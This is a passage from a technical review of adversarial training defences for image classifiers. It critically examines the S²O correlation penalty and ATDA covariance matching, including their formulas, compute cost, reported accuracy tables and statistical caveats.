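$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&1&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac32&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12&\tfrac32&-\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&\tfrac32\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac13&-\tfrac13\\ -\tfrac13&1&-\tfrac13\\ -\tfrac13&-\tfrac13&1\end{pmatrix}$$

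The squared norm of C is 3 + 6 × ¼ = 4.5. The squared norm of A is 3 + 6 × 1/9, or about 3.67. Apart from the sign, each off-diagonal entry of A is a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two features after controlling for the others. In this example, the third feature accounts for part of the correlation between the first two, so it falls from ½ to ⅓.

DeCov is a simpler penalty that works on the covariance directly. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* to reduce ordinary overfitting. DeCov subtracts each feature's mean over the batch, computes the covariance matrix, and penalizes half the sum of its squared off-diagonal entries. For the three features above, the penalty is ½ × 6 × ¼ = 0.75. Halving every feature divides the penalty by 16, so a network can lower it just by shrinking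 its features, which S²O's rescaling prevents.

With many features, the two penalties can differ greatly. Suppose all 512 features have correlations of 0.5 with each other, as they might if one common factor influenced them all. The squared norm of the correlation matrix is 65,920, against a minimum of 512, so DeCov would penalize the common factor heavily. The partial correlations are only about 0.002, because the other 510 features determine the common factor almost perfectly. The squared norm of A is 513, so S²O would barely penalize it.

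S²O's penalty is much larger when a few features nearly determine another. If two features are independent with variance 1 and a third is their sum plus noise with variance 0.01, the squared norm of the correlation matrix is about 5, while that of A is about 8.9, close to the maximum of 9. S²O as Jin and colleagues define it therefore mainly penalizes redundancy, and it can leave pairs of features strongly correlated.

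The inverse also makes the missing subtraction of the mean less important. If 512 independent features all have mean 1 and variance 1, their rescaled second-moment matrix has 0.5 in every off-diagonal position, as in the example with a common factor. Without the inverse, the penalty would treat these features as strongly correlated. The inverse almost removes this effect.

### The training step and its cost

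For plain adversarial training of ResNet-18, one step of the method as Jin and colleagues define it looks like this:

```
for each batch of 128 images x with labels y:
    x_adv = attack x with 10 steps of PGD

    penalty = 0
    for each input set z in (x, x_adv):
        F = features of z entering the last layer     # 128 × 512
        M = transpose(F) · F / 128                    # second moments
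        P = inverse(M)
        A[i,j] = P[i,j] / sqrt(P[i,i] · P[j,j])
        penalty = penalty + sum of all A[i,j]²

    J = cross-entropy loss on (x_adv, y)
    update all weights with the gradient of J + α · penalty
```

The attack itself doesn't change. To combine S²O with TRADES, a trainer replaces J with the TRADES objective and keeps the rest.

Jin and colleagues report that an epoch of ℓ∞ adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took 309 seconds without S²O and 368 seconds with it, which is 19% longer. Over 200 epochs, that adds about three and a quarter hours. Across their three datasets and two norms, the increase ranged from 17% to 26%. Penalizing only the adversarial features cut the time to 340 seconds per epoch. It also lowered clean accuracy from 83.65% to 82.89% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 55.11% to 55.02%, so penalizing the clean features as well seems to mainly improve clean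 accuracy.

The extra time may come more from running the network than from the matrices. Ten attack steps and one weight update need about eleven forward and backward passes, so each pass takes roughly 28 of the 309 seconds. Including the clean features also adds 28 seconds. Plain adversarial training never runs the network on the clean images, so S²O needs an extra pass to get those features. TRADES already makes that pass, so S²O should add relatively less time to it.

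### Inverting the matrix when the batch is small

The pseudocode inverts the second-moment matrix, but with a batch of 128 images this matrix has no inverse. The batch gives 128 feature vectors, which span at most 128 of the 512 dimensions, so at least 384 of the matrix's eigenvalues are zero. WideResNet-34-10, the larger residual network, has 640 features at this point, so with the same batch size at least 512 eigenvalues are zero.

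Adding a small constant to the diagonal would make the matrix invertible, but the result would mostly describe the directions that the batch missed. If the constant is tiny and the 384 missing directions cover the features evenly, the squared norm of A is about 683 regardless of the true correlations, whereas uncorrelated features should give 512. A larger constant would reduce this distortion, but it would also pull A towards the identity matrix and weaken the penalty. Another option is to average the second-moment matrix over at least four batches of 128, since fewer could not cover all 512 dimensions.

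Jin and colleagues don't discuss the problem in either paper. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, they mention a "fast approximate method" that penalizes highly correlated pairs of features, and leave the details to their released code. In the code's README, they tell users to change two constants from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.98 and 0.02 for one of the CIFAR-100 experiments. Each pair adds up to 1, which would suit a running average over batches, but Jin and colleagues don't explain what the constants multiply.

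A penalty on correlated pairs needs no inverse, so it would avoid the problem of small batches. But for the 512 features with a common factor, it would act on every pair if 0.5 counted as a high correlation, while a penalty on the normalized inverse would have almost no effect on them. The 2026 paper doesn't make clear which version produced the results. Jin and colleagues describe A in the introduction as the normalized covariance of the features, but later define it as the normalized inverse. The training times for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN are identical in both papers, so they probably come from the 2022 implementation. If that implementation penalizes correlated pairs directly, the method behind those results is closer to DeCov than the derivation suggests.

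## S²O: the reported gains and how large they are

S²O improved robust accuracy in most of the published experiments, usually by 1 to 2 points under PGD-20 and by less under AutoAttack. Jin and colleagues ran all the experiments themselves. In most, they trained one network with an existing method and another with the same method plus the S²O penalty, then attacked both.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), with ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10. Training lasted 200 epochs, and the learning rate fell by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150.

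### The gains under PGD-20 and AutoAttack

Besides plain adversarial training (AT), TRADES and AWP, Jin and colleagues added S²O to MART, AVMixup and AR-AT. MART uses a different loss for images that the model misclassifies. AVMixup trains on blends of clean and attacked images, with softened labels. AR-AT, from *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda et al., 2024), trains the network to give an attacked image nearly the same features as the clean one.

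The table shows accuracy in percent without and with S²O, under ℓ∞ attacks unless marked ℓ2. WRN stands for WideResNet-34-10.

| Data, network | Base method | Clean gain | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AT | +1.24 | 52.77 → 55.11 (+2.34) | 47.1 → 48.3 (+1.2) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | +1.26 | 53.81 → 55.20 (+1.39) | 48.6 → 49.5 (+0.9) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES+AWP | +1.49 | 56.18 → 57.29 (+1.11) | 51.7 → 52.4 (+0.7) |
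| CIFAR-10, WRN | TRADES | +1.69 | 56.82 → 58.34 (+1.52) | 52.7 → 54.1 (+1.4) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | TRADES+AWP | +1.02 | 59.67 → 61.12 (+1.45) | 56.2 → 55.9 (−0.3) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | MART | +0.40 | 58.31 → 59.29 (+0.98) | 51.2 → 54.1 (+2.9) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | AVMixup | +1.16 | 59.75 → 60.43 (+0.68) | 39.7 → 39.3 (−0.4) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | AR-AT | −0.44 | not reported | 50.77 → 53.16 (+2.39) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | AT | +0.94 | 49.21 → 50.53 (+1.32) | 43.1 → 44.6 (+1.5) |
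| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | AT | +0.51 | 50.76 → 52.93 (+2.17) | 44.9 → 45.7 (+0.8) |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | TRADES | +3.02 | 32.11 → 33.06 (+0.95) | 26.9 → 27.6 (+0.7) |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | TRADES+AWP | +3.90 | 34.04 → 35.95 (+1.91) | 28.5 → 29.9 (+1.4) |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | AR-AT | −0.15 | not reported | 24.18 → 27.09 (+2.91) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | AT | +0.43 | 28.02 → 30.58 (+2.56) | **not reported** |
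| SVHN, ResNet-18 | AT | +0.22 | 60.91 → 64.83 (+3.92) | **not reported** |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | AT | +0.74 | 68.83 → 69.42 (+0.59) | **not reported** |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | AT | +1.11 | 42.20 → 44.07 (+1.87) | **not reported** |
| SVHN, ResNet-18, ℓ2 | AT | +0.91 | 66.76 → 76.19 (+9.43) | **not reported** |

Eleven of these comparisons have results for both attacks, with an average gain of 1.44 points under PGD-20 and 0.98 under AutoAttack. Without MART, the averages are 1.48 and 0.79, so the gain under AutoAttack is just over half the gain under PGD-20. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in nine comparisons and fell in two.

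AVMixup is a poor base for testing S²O, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. Without the penalty, its accuracy is 59.75% under PGD-20, 49.51% under 100-step PGD, and 39.7% under AutoAttack. A small gain under PGD-20 is very weak evidence of robustness in such a model. The fall with TRADES+AWP on the WideResNet matters more because that model had the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the 2022 paper.

### Sampling error and differences between training runs

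The CIFAR test sets have 10,000 images each. If a model's true robust accuracy is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{10{,}000}}$$

which is 0.5 points for p near one half. If the errors of the two networks were independent, the standard error of a gain would be about 0.7 points. A gain of 1.2 would then be only 1.7 standard errors, while a gain of 2.34 would be 3.3.

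But both networks are tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The standard error of the gain therefore depends on how many images one network gets right under attack and the other gets wrong. If that happens for 10% of the images, the standard error is about 0.32 points. A gain of 1.2 points is then nearly four standard errors, a change of 0.7 is borderline, and a change of 0.3 is within the error. Jin and colleagues don't publish results image by image, so the actual percentage is unknown.

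Sampling error does not include the randomness of training. Two runs of the same method produce different networks because they start from different random weights and use the data in a different order. Jin and colleagues ran three trials and omitted the standard deviations because they were all below 0.40 points. If the standard deviation were 0.40 points, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of 0.33 points. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs.

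*Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), from another group, reports smaller variation. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 47.63% ± 0.08 for plain adversarial training and 49.37% ± 0.08 for TRADES. Its clean accuracies are close to those of Jin and colleagues' ResNet-18 baselines. If S²O training varies just as little, chance differences between runs can't explain gains of about 1 point.

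S²O also improved the result in nine of eleven comparisons, which would be unlikely if the penalty did nothing. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because nine of the eleven use the same CIFAR-10 test images. Still, this consistency makes a small average improvement under AutoAttack more credible than most of the individual gains.

### Why PGD-20 shows larger gains

A third attack, CW-20, helps explain the difference. It follows the same 20-step procedure as PGD-20, but its loss compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the other classes. PGD-20 uses cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the model is. In the ten comparisons with results for both attacks, the average gain is 1.35 points under PGD-20 and 0.69 under CW-20. The gain for VGG16 falls from 1.32 points to 0.14. Only AVMixup gains more under CW-20.

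Because these attacks differ only in their loss, part of the PGD-20 gain probably comes from making cross-entropy less useful to the attacker. S²O changes the features entering the last layer, so it may well change the model's confidence too. The published results don't include the confidence levels needed to test this.

More attack steps also reduce the gain. When PGD runs for 100 steps instead of 20, the ResNet-18 trained with TRADES drops 0.12 points, and the one trained with TRADES and S²O drops 0.47. With TRADES+AWP, the drop is 0.28 without S²O and 0.78 with it. The drop is also larger with S²O for both methods on the WideResNet and for MART, but not for AVMixup. So PGD-20 seems to be further from the worst case on the S²O models than on the baselines.

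These differences are small, and some of the gain usually remains under AutoAttack, so S²O does more than make one attack less effective. But the results for different values of α show that the gain under PGD-20 is not a reliable measure of the gain under AutoAttack.

### The strength of the penalty

Jin and colleagues varied the penalty strength α for plain adversarial training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first row has no penalty. The last column shows the robust generalization gap under PGD-20.

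| α | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD-20, training data | PGD-20, test data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.41 | 47.1 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 |
| 0.05 | 83.22 | 48.5 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 |
| 0.1 | 83.65 | 48.3 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 |
| 0.2 | 83.43 | 47.8 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 |
| 0.3 | 82.89 | 46.5 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 |
| 0.4 | 82.54 | 46.7 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 |

At α = 0.3, PGD-20 accuracy on the test data rises by 1.47 points, while AutoAttack accuracy falls by 0.6 points. The fall could be chance, but the PGD-20 gain does not appear under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. Someone tuning the method with PGD-20 alone would see α = 0.3 as a clear improvement.

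The robust generalization gap is just as misleading here. It is smallest at α = 0.3, where AutoAttack accuracy is lowest. The gap shrinks by 4.44 points at that setting, but 2.97 of those points come from lower training accuracy and only 1.47 from higher test accuracy. At α = 0.4, almost the entire reduction comes from lower training accuracy. At α = 0.1, test accuracy rises by 2.34 points and training accuracy falls by only 0.83, which is much closer to what we would expect from the theory of S²O.

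The best α is 0.1 under PGD-20 and 0.05 under AutoAttack, although the difference between 48.5% and 48.3% is too small to matter. The useful range for this network seems to be about 0.05 to 0.2, which excludes the default of 0.3.

The default may still suit other methods. With TRADES, α = 0.3 gave AutoAttack gains of 0.9 points on ResNet-18 and 1.4 on the WideResNet. TRADES multiplies its own penalty by 6 in these experiments, so the same α may have relatively less influence on training. But Jin and colleagues report no table of α values for TRADES, AWP or MART, or for any other dataset.

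### Choosing α and the checkpoint

Reporting the best of several settings tends to overstate the gain. The baseline has no α to choose, while S²O was tested with five values. If all five were equally good and their measured accuracies varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best would be about 0.5 points too high on average. That is too small to explain the PGD-20 gain of 2.34 points. It matters more for gains of around 1 point, although the inflation should be smaller under AutoAttack, where α = 0.1 isn't the best value.

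The choice of checkpoint, the saved state of the network at a particular epoch, raises a similar problem. In the code's README, Jin and colleagues write that they got the "best performance between epoch 100-110" for plain adversarial training and TRADES, and between epochs 100 and 200 for TRADES+AWP and MART. They don't say in either paper which images they used to pick the checkpoint. If they used the test images, the reported accuracies are somewhat too high. The README also lists the same accuracies as the 2022 paper, so it is unclear whether the tables contain averages over three runs or the best result.

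The baseline probably received similar treatment. Its robust generalization gap was only 9.56 points, far below the 41 points that training for the full 200 epochs can produce. Early stopping had apparently removed most of the gap before S²O reduced it further. If Jin and colleagues chose both checkpoints the same way, the resulting bias should largely cancel in a comparison of the two networks.

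A cleaner design would set aside some training images, choose α and the checkpoint on those, and run AutoAttack on the test set only once. It would also tune the baseline just as thoroughly. TRADES has its own coefficient, and retuning it might produce part of the same gain.

### The role of clean accuracy

S²O raised clean accuracy in every comparison in the first table except the two with AR-AT. This is an advantage because methods that improve robustness often lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the penalty added 3.02 points to TRADES and 3.90 to TRADES+AWP, far more than sampling error could explain.

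Higher clean accuracy also makes the robust gain harder to interpret, because an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly both before and after the attack. Dividing AutoAttack accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. For ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, this share was 57.2% without S²O and 57.7% with it. For TRADES on CIFAR-100, it fell from 44.6% to 43.5% with S²O.

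Across the seven ResNet-18 and WideResNet comparisons with plain adversarial training, TRADES or TRADES+AWP, the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack changed by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, and it fell in four. In these comparisons, S²O seems to make the classifier more accurate overall, with robust accuracy rising roughly in proportion to clean accuracy. This is still an improvement, since a model could easily gain clean accuracy only on images that an attacker can flip, but it is different from making correct predictions harder to overturn.

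AWP does make correct predictions harder to overturn. Adding it to TRADES on ResNet-18 raised the share of correct predictions that survived attack from 58.6% to 62.8%. In the same experiments, AWP added 3.1 points of AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 and 3.5 on the WideResNet, compared with 0.9 and 1.4 for S²O. On CIFAR-100, AWP added 1.6 points and S²O added 0.7. AWP is the better choice for someone who wants the most robust model and can add only one of the two. S²O is more attractive if clean accuracy matters as well.

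### MART and AR-AT

With MART, S²O raises accuracy by 2.9 points under AutoAttack, but by only 0.78 to 1.03 points under all the other attacks. MART's accuracy under AutoAttack is 3.1 points lower than under CW-20 without S²O, and 1.0 point lower with it. To explain this, the penalty would have to help specifically against whatever AutoAttack exploits in MART.

MART leaves room for such an improvement. In *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*, a MART model's accuracy falls from 54.02% under PGD-20 to 47.49% under AutoAttack, a drop of 6.5 points, compared with 3.4 for TRADES. S²O might reduce this weakness. But the pattern is the opposite of the one with TRADES+AWP on the same network, and the 2026 paper doesn't retest MART with S²O, so the result still needs to be replicated.

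The gains with AR-AT are more convincing because they appear on two datasets and are large compared with the variation between runs. Waseda and colleagues trained AR-AT five times and found standard deviations of 0.50 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on CIFAR-100. S²O raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.39 and 2.91 points, respectively, and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point.

S²O improved robustness more, and reduced clean accuracy less, than simply training against stronger attacks would have. When Waseda and colleagues raised the perturbation budget used to train AR-AT from 8/255 to 9/255, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 1.4 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.0.

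Jin and colleagues conclude that AR-AT with S²O surpasses existing approaches in the sum of clean and robust accuracy. Their table leaves out a stronger version of AR-AT that uses stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from several points in training. Waseda and colleagues report it in the same table as plain AR-AT:

| | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | Sum | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Sum |
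|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-AT | 90.89 | 50.77 | 141.66 | 72.51 | 24.18 | 96.70 |
| AR-AT + S²O | 90.45 | 53.16 | 143.61 | 72.36 | 27.09 | 99.45 |
| AR-AT + SWA | 90.06 | 54.03 | 144.09 | 72.37 | 27.31 | 99.69 |

SWA gives slightly higher AutoAttack accuracy and a slightly higher sum on both datasets, but the two additions are about equally good by this measure. Jin and colleagues don't report results for the two combined. If both mainly reduce overfitting, combining them may gain little over using either one alone.

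### Results without AutoAttack

The largest reported gain is 9.43 points, on SVHN under ℓ2 attacks. The other ℓ2 gains are much smaller, at 0.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.87 on CIFAR-100, and sampling error can't explain a difference this large. The baseline may have trained unusually badly, or PGD-20 may have failed on the S²O model. An AutoAttack figure would help distinguish between these explanations, but there is none for this gain.

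All the results for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and SVHN used α = 0.3. At that value, the CIFAR-10 model improved under PGD-20 but got slightly worse under AutoAttack, so the same could have happened on the other two datasets.

Transfer attacks provide some direct evidence of a problem on SVHN under ℓ∞ attacks. Jin and colleagues computed adversarial images on a separate adversarially trained network and then tested the S²O model on them. Such attacks are normally weaker than direct ones because they don't use the target's gradients. On CIFAR-10, the S²O model's accuracy was 63.87% under transferred PGD-20 images and 55.11% under direct PGD-20. On SVHN, the transfer attack was slightly stronger than the direct one, reducing accuracy to 64.31% compared with 64.83%.

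The SVHN baseline behaved normally, with 63.76% under transfer and 60.91% under direct attack. PGD-20 therefore probably overstates the S²O model's robustness on SVHN, and the 3.92-point gain with it. Under the transfer attack, the gain was only 0.55 points. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it was 1.24 points in both cases, which is some independent support for a modest improvement there. (Jin and colleagues also report gains under BPDA, an attack for defences that block gradients.)

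### The 2026 additions

Jin and colleagues extended the experiments to models trained on generated images, to attacks in several norms and to vision transformers. They report AutoAttack results for all of these but don't give the number of training runs.

For the generated images, they started from WideResNet-28-10 models that Pang and colleagues (2022) and Wang and colleagues (2023) had trained using a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They then trained these models with S²O for five more epochs on a million generated images, at a learning rate of 0.001. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 61.0% to 61.4% on CIFAR-10, from 31.0% to 31.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 31.3% to 31.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy rose by at most 0.32 points.

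Jin and colleagues compare the fine-tuned models with the original ones, but not with models trained for the same five epochs without the penalty, so their results don't isolate the effect of S²O. Five extra epochs at a low learning rate could easily improve a model by a few tenths of a point even without the penalty. Because the fine-tuned network starts out identical to the original, the two may disagree on few images, and even a gain of 0.4 points could be statistically significant. But the extra training could still have caused that gain. The results show that S²O can be added to a strong model without harming it, but they don't show that it improves the model.

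The experiments with several norms measure union accuracy, the share of images on which the model withstands ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks alike. The ℓ1 attacks are limited by the sum of the absolute changes to the input. When Jin and colleagues added S²O to Jiang and Singh's method on ResNet-18, union accuracy rose from 59.1% to 59.9% with smaller attack budgets and from 37.1% to 37.5% with larger ones. With the larger budgets, accuracy rose by 1.5 points under ℓ1 attacks but stayed at 43.4% under ℓ∞ attacks. Union accuracy can't exceed the model's accuracy under the attack it withstands least well, which was ℓ2 in this case, so most of the ℓ1 gain did not raise union accuracy.

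Jin and colleagues adversarially trained two vision transformers, ViT-B and DeiT-S, for 40 epochs after pretraining on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, S²O raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.33% to 48.97% for ViT-B and from 47.26% to 48.36% for DeiT-S. These gains of 0.64 and 1.10 points are similar to those for residual networks, so the effect may carry over to networks that the theorem doesn't cover.

The gains look larger on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 64.20% to 66.40% for ViT-B and from 60.20% to 63.60% for DeiT-S. Jin and colleagues don't state how many images they tested on, but all eight clean and robust accuracies for Imagenette are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 images, each counting for 0.2 points. With the 3,925 validation images in the Imagenette version that Waseda and colleagues used, eight results would almost never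 all be multiples of 0.2 by chance.

If the test set had 500 images, the gains amount to 11 images for ViT-B and 17 for DeiT-S, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.1 or 2.2 points. If the two networks disagreed on 10% of the images, the standard error of the gain would be 1.4 points, so the ViT-B gain could easily be chance and the DeiT-S gain would be suggestive. Jin and colleagues call the improvements on Imagenette particularly pronounced, but the test set is too small to show that they are larger than those on CIFAR-10.

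### Results from other groups

No independent group appears to have published a replication of S²O. Waseda and colleagues list its accuracy under AutoAttack as 54.10% on CIFAR-10 and 27.60% on CIFAR-100 in their comparison of defences. They mark both figures as copied from the original paper, although they retrained several other methods themselves.

A replication would be useful because Waseda and colleagues' retrained baselines differ from Jin and colleagues' results by at least as much as most of the gains from S²O. For TRADES on the WideResNet, Waseda and colleagues measured 51.75% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.7% in Jin and colleagues' experiments. For MART, the figures are 49.11% and 51.2%. For plain adversarial training of ResNet-18, they are 42.42% and 47.1%. Waseda and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on a different schedule, which probably explains part of the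 difference.

The apparent size of a gain can depend on the baseline. The TRADES model in *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness* reaches 49.37% under AutoAttack without S²O, almost the same as the 49.5% that Jin and colleagues report with it, though the S²O model has higher clean accuracy (84.15% compared with 82.41%). For TRADES+AWP, however, Jin and colleagues report the higher baseline, 51.7% compared with 50.31% in *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*. Comparisons across papers are too rough to confirm a difference of 1 point, so a replication would have to train both the baseline and the S²O model in the same setup.

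The released code makes this feasible for some of the results. Its README has commands for four CIFAR-10 experiments: plain adversarial training on ResNet-18, and TRADES, TRADES+AWP and MART on the WideResNet. These cover both the 2.9-point gain with MART and the 0.3-point loss with TRADES+AWP. The README has no command for SVHN, where the gains most need checking.

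## Matching the covariance of clean and adversarial outputs

Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation (ATDA) is the main example of a method that matches the covariance matrix of the network's scores on clean images with that of its scores on attacked copies. S²O instead lowers correlations within a set of features.

### Correlation alignment

The idea comes from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers that learn from one kind of data and are used on another. For example, a developer may have labels for product photos from a shop's website but not for webcam photos of the same objects. Correlation alignment (CORAL) trains the network so that its features have the same covariance on both kinds of photo. The covariance is computed from the features alone, so the webcam photos don't need labels.

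Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, added this penalty to the training of a deep network:

$$\ell_{CORAL}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2$$

C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of d features on the source data (the website photos) and the target data (the webcam photos), computed on each batch. The penalty is zero if the matrices are equal, which also happens if the network maps every image to the same point. Sun and Saenko therefore combine the penalty with an ordinary classification loss, and weight it so that the two losses are about equal at the end of training.

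They tested the method on 31 kinds of object photographed in three settings. Average accuracy in a new setting was 72.1%, compared with 70.1% without adaptation and 70.6% for a method that matches only the means. Matching covariances therefore worked somewhat better than matching means in that test.

### The ATDA loss

Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, treat clean images as the source domain and attacked images as the target domain. They wanted to improve FGSM training. FGSM takes little compute, but it moves pixel values up or down by the full ε, so the network never trains on the smaller changes that the budget also allows. They regard FGSM images as a small, unrepresentative sample of all adversarial images and use domain adaptation to make up for the missing ones.

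The analogy is loose because webcam photos stay the same while a network trains, whereas an attacker makes new images for each network. ATDA also computes its statistics from the same FGSM images, so the statistics contain no direct information about other attacks. Any benefit against those attacks has to come from how the penalty changes the network.

ATDA works on the logits, the k class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Song and colleagues assume that the logits follow a normal distribution in each domain, which a mean and a covariance describe completely. They penalize the difference in both:

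$$\mathcal{L}_{cov}=\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|C_{ij}-C'_{ij}|,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{mean}=\frac1k\sum_i|\bar z_i-\bar z'_i|$$

C and z̄ are the covariance and mean of the clean logits, and C′ and z̄′ are those of the attacked logits. Unlike Deep CORAL, which sums squared differences, ATDA sums absolute differences.

A classifier with two outputs shows why the covariance matters. Suppose half the images belong to class A and get clean logits of (2, −2), while the other half belong to class B and get (−2, 2). An attack weakens every prediction, so the logits become (0.5, −0.5) for class A and (−0.5, 0.5) for class B. Both means are (0, 0), because the attack lowers the first score on class A images and raises it equally on class B images. The covariances are very different:

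$$C=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad C'=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.25\\-0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The mean term is zero, although the attack has cut the correct class's lead from 4 to 1. The covariance term is 3.75. Something similar could easily happen in practice, because an attack that pushes each image away from its own class has little effect on the average output over balanced classes.

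A third term uses the labels. ATDA keeps a running centre c_j of the logits for each class j, and averages the following over all clean and attacked images and all wrong classes n:

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\|z-c_y\|_1-\|z-c_n\|_1}\big)$$

This is small if an image's logits z are much closer to the centre of the correct class y than to the other centres. The full objective is

$$L(x,y)+L(x',y)+\lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{cov}+\mathcal{L}_{mean}+\mathcal{L}_{class})$$

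where L is the classification loss, x′ is the attacked copy of x, and λ is 1/3 in all the experiments. In the two-output example, the covariance term adds 1.25 to the objective, while the classification loss on an attacked image is only 0.31. The balance depends on the scale of the logits, because doubling them all quadruples the covariance term without changing any decision.

Small batches cause less trouble for ATDA than for S²O. Song and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with batches of 32 images, far too few to estimate a 100 × 100 covariance matrix well. But ATDA doesn't invert the matrix, and it computes the clean and adversarial matrices from the same 32 images, so much of the sampling noise should cancel.

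### The original results

Song and colleagues published before AutoAttack existed. Their strongest attack was usually PGD, which they started from the clean image instead of a random point. They trained small convolutional networks and compared ATDA with ordinary FGSM training and other methods. They also added the three penalty terms to PGD training.

The table gives accuracy in percent without and with these terms. All budgets are in ℓ∞, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

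| Data | Budget | Attack in training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | FGSM | 90.9 → 85.5 | 7.4 → 68.6 |
| SVHN | 0.02 | FGSM | 86.6 → 82.9 | 44.4 → 53.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | FGSM | 86.2 → 84.8 | 49.5 → 58.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | FGSM | 58.7 → 61.6 | 18.0 → 26.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | PGD | 85.3 → 83.2 | 76.5 → 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | PGD | 83.4 → 83.4 | 53.0 → 60.2 |
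| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | PGD | 55.4 → 59.4 | 24.0 → 30.9 |

These gains are much larger than those of S²O. The largest is on Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), where the model from plain FGSM training classified 88.8% of FGSM images correctly but only 7.4% of PGD images. ATDA raised the PGD figure to 68.6%, still below the 76.5% from plain PGD training.

On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed: ATDA with FGSM reached 58.1%, while plain PGD training reached only 53.0%. The added terms probably did more there than make up for a weak training attack, perhaps by reducing overfitting. A poorly tuned baseline could also explain it, since Song and colleagues write that they tuned the networks only enough to make them work. (PGD training failed entirely on SVHN, with 19.6% accuracy on clean and attacked images alike, with or without the added terms.)

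In their ablation study, Song and colleagues add or remove the covariance and mean terms together, so the experiments don't show how much the covariance contributes. The pair accounted for most of the improvement, while the class term helped less consistently. The mean term alone might have produced much of the gain.

### Later tests of ATDA

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released CIFAR-10 model at the original budget of 4/255 and measured 56.51% accuracy, only 1.59 points below the reported figure. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the weakest of the four attacks and left accuracy at 64.67%, so there is no sign of gradient masking. The model's robustness is real, but Croce and Hein did not test the FGSM baseline, so the 8.6-point gain over that baseline remains unconfirmed.

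The budget of 4/255 is half the usual one, which matters for single-step training because FGSM training at larger budgets often ends in catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist FGSM but loses its resistance to stronger attacks. In one run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose around epoch 13 while accuracy under 10-step PGD collapsed.

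*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that plain FGSM training of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 61.58% at 4/255 and 0.00% at 8/255, although clean accuracy at 8/255 was still 84.89%. Plain FGSM training can therefore work at ATDA's budget of 4/255 without matching distributions, at least in a much larger network. We can't tell from Croce and Hein's result whether ATDA would prevent the collapse at 8/255.

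Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, found that ATDA could fail in just this way. They retrained it with the original learning rate of 0.001 and with a rate ten times lower, then attacked it with FGSM and with 30-step PGD:

| Data | Learning rate | FGSM | PGD from the clean image | PGD from a random point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
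| MNIST | 0.001 | 96.37 | 73.97 | 54.75 |
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 98.03 | 19.91 | 1.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.001 | 83.59 | 49.41 | 32.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0001 | 84.03 | 33.82 | 11.37 |

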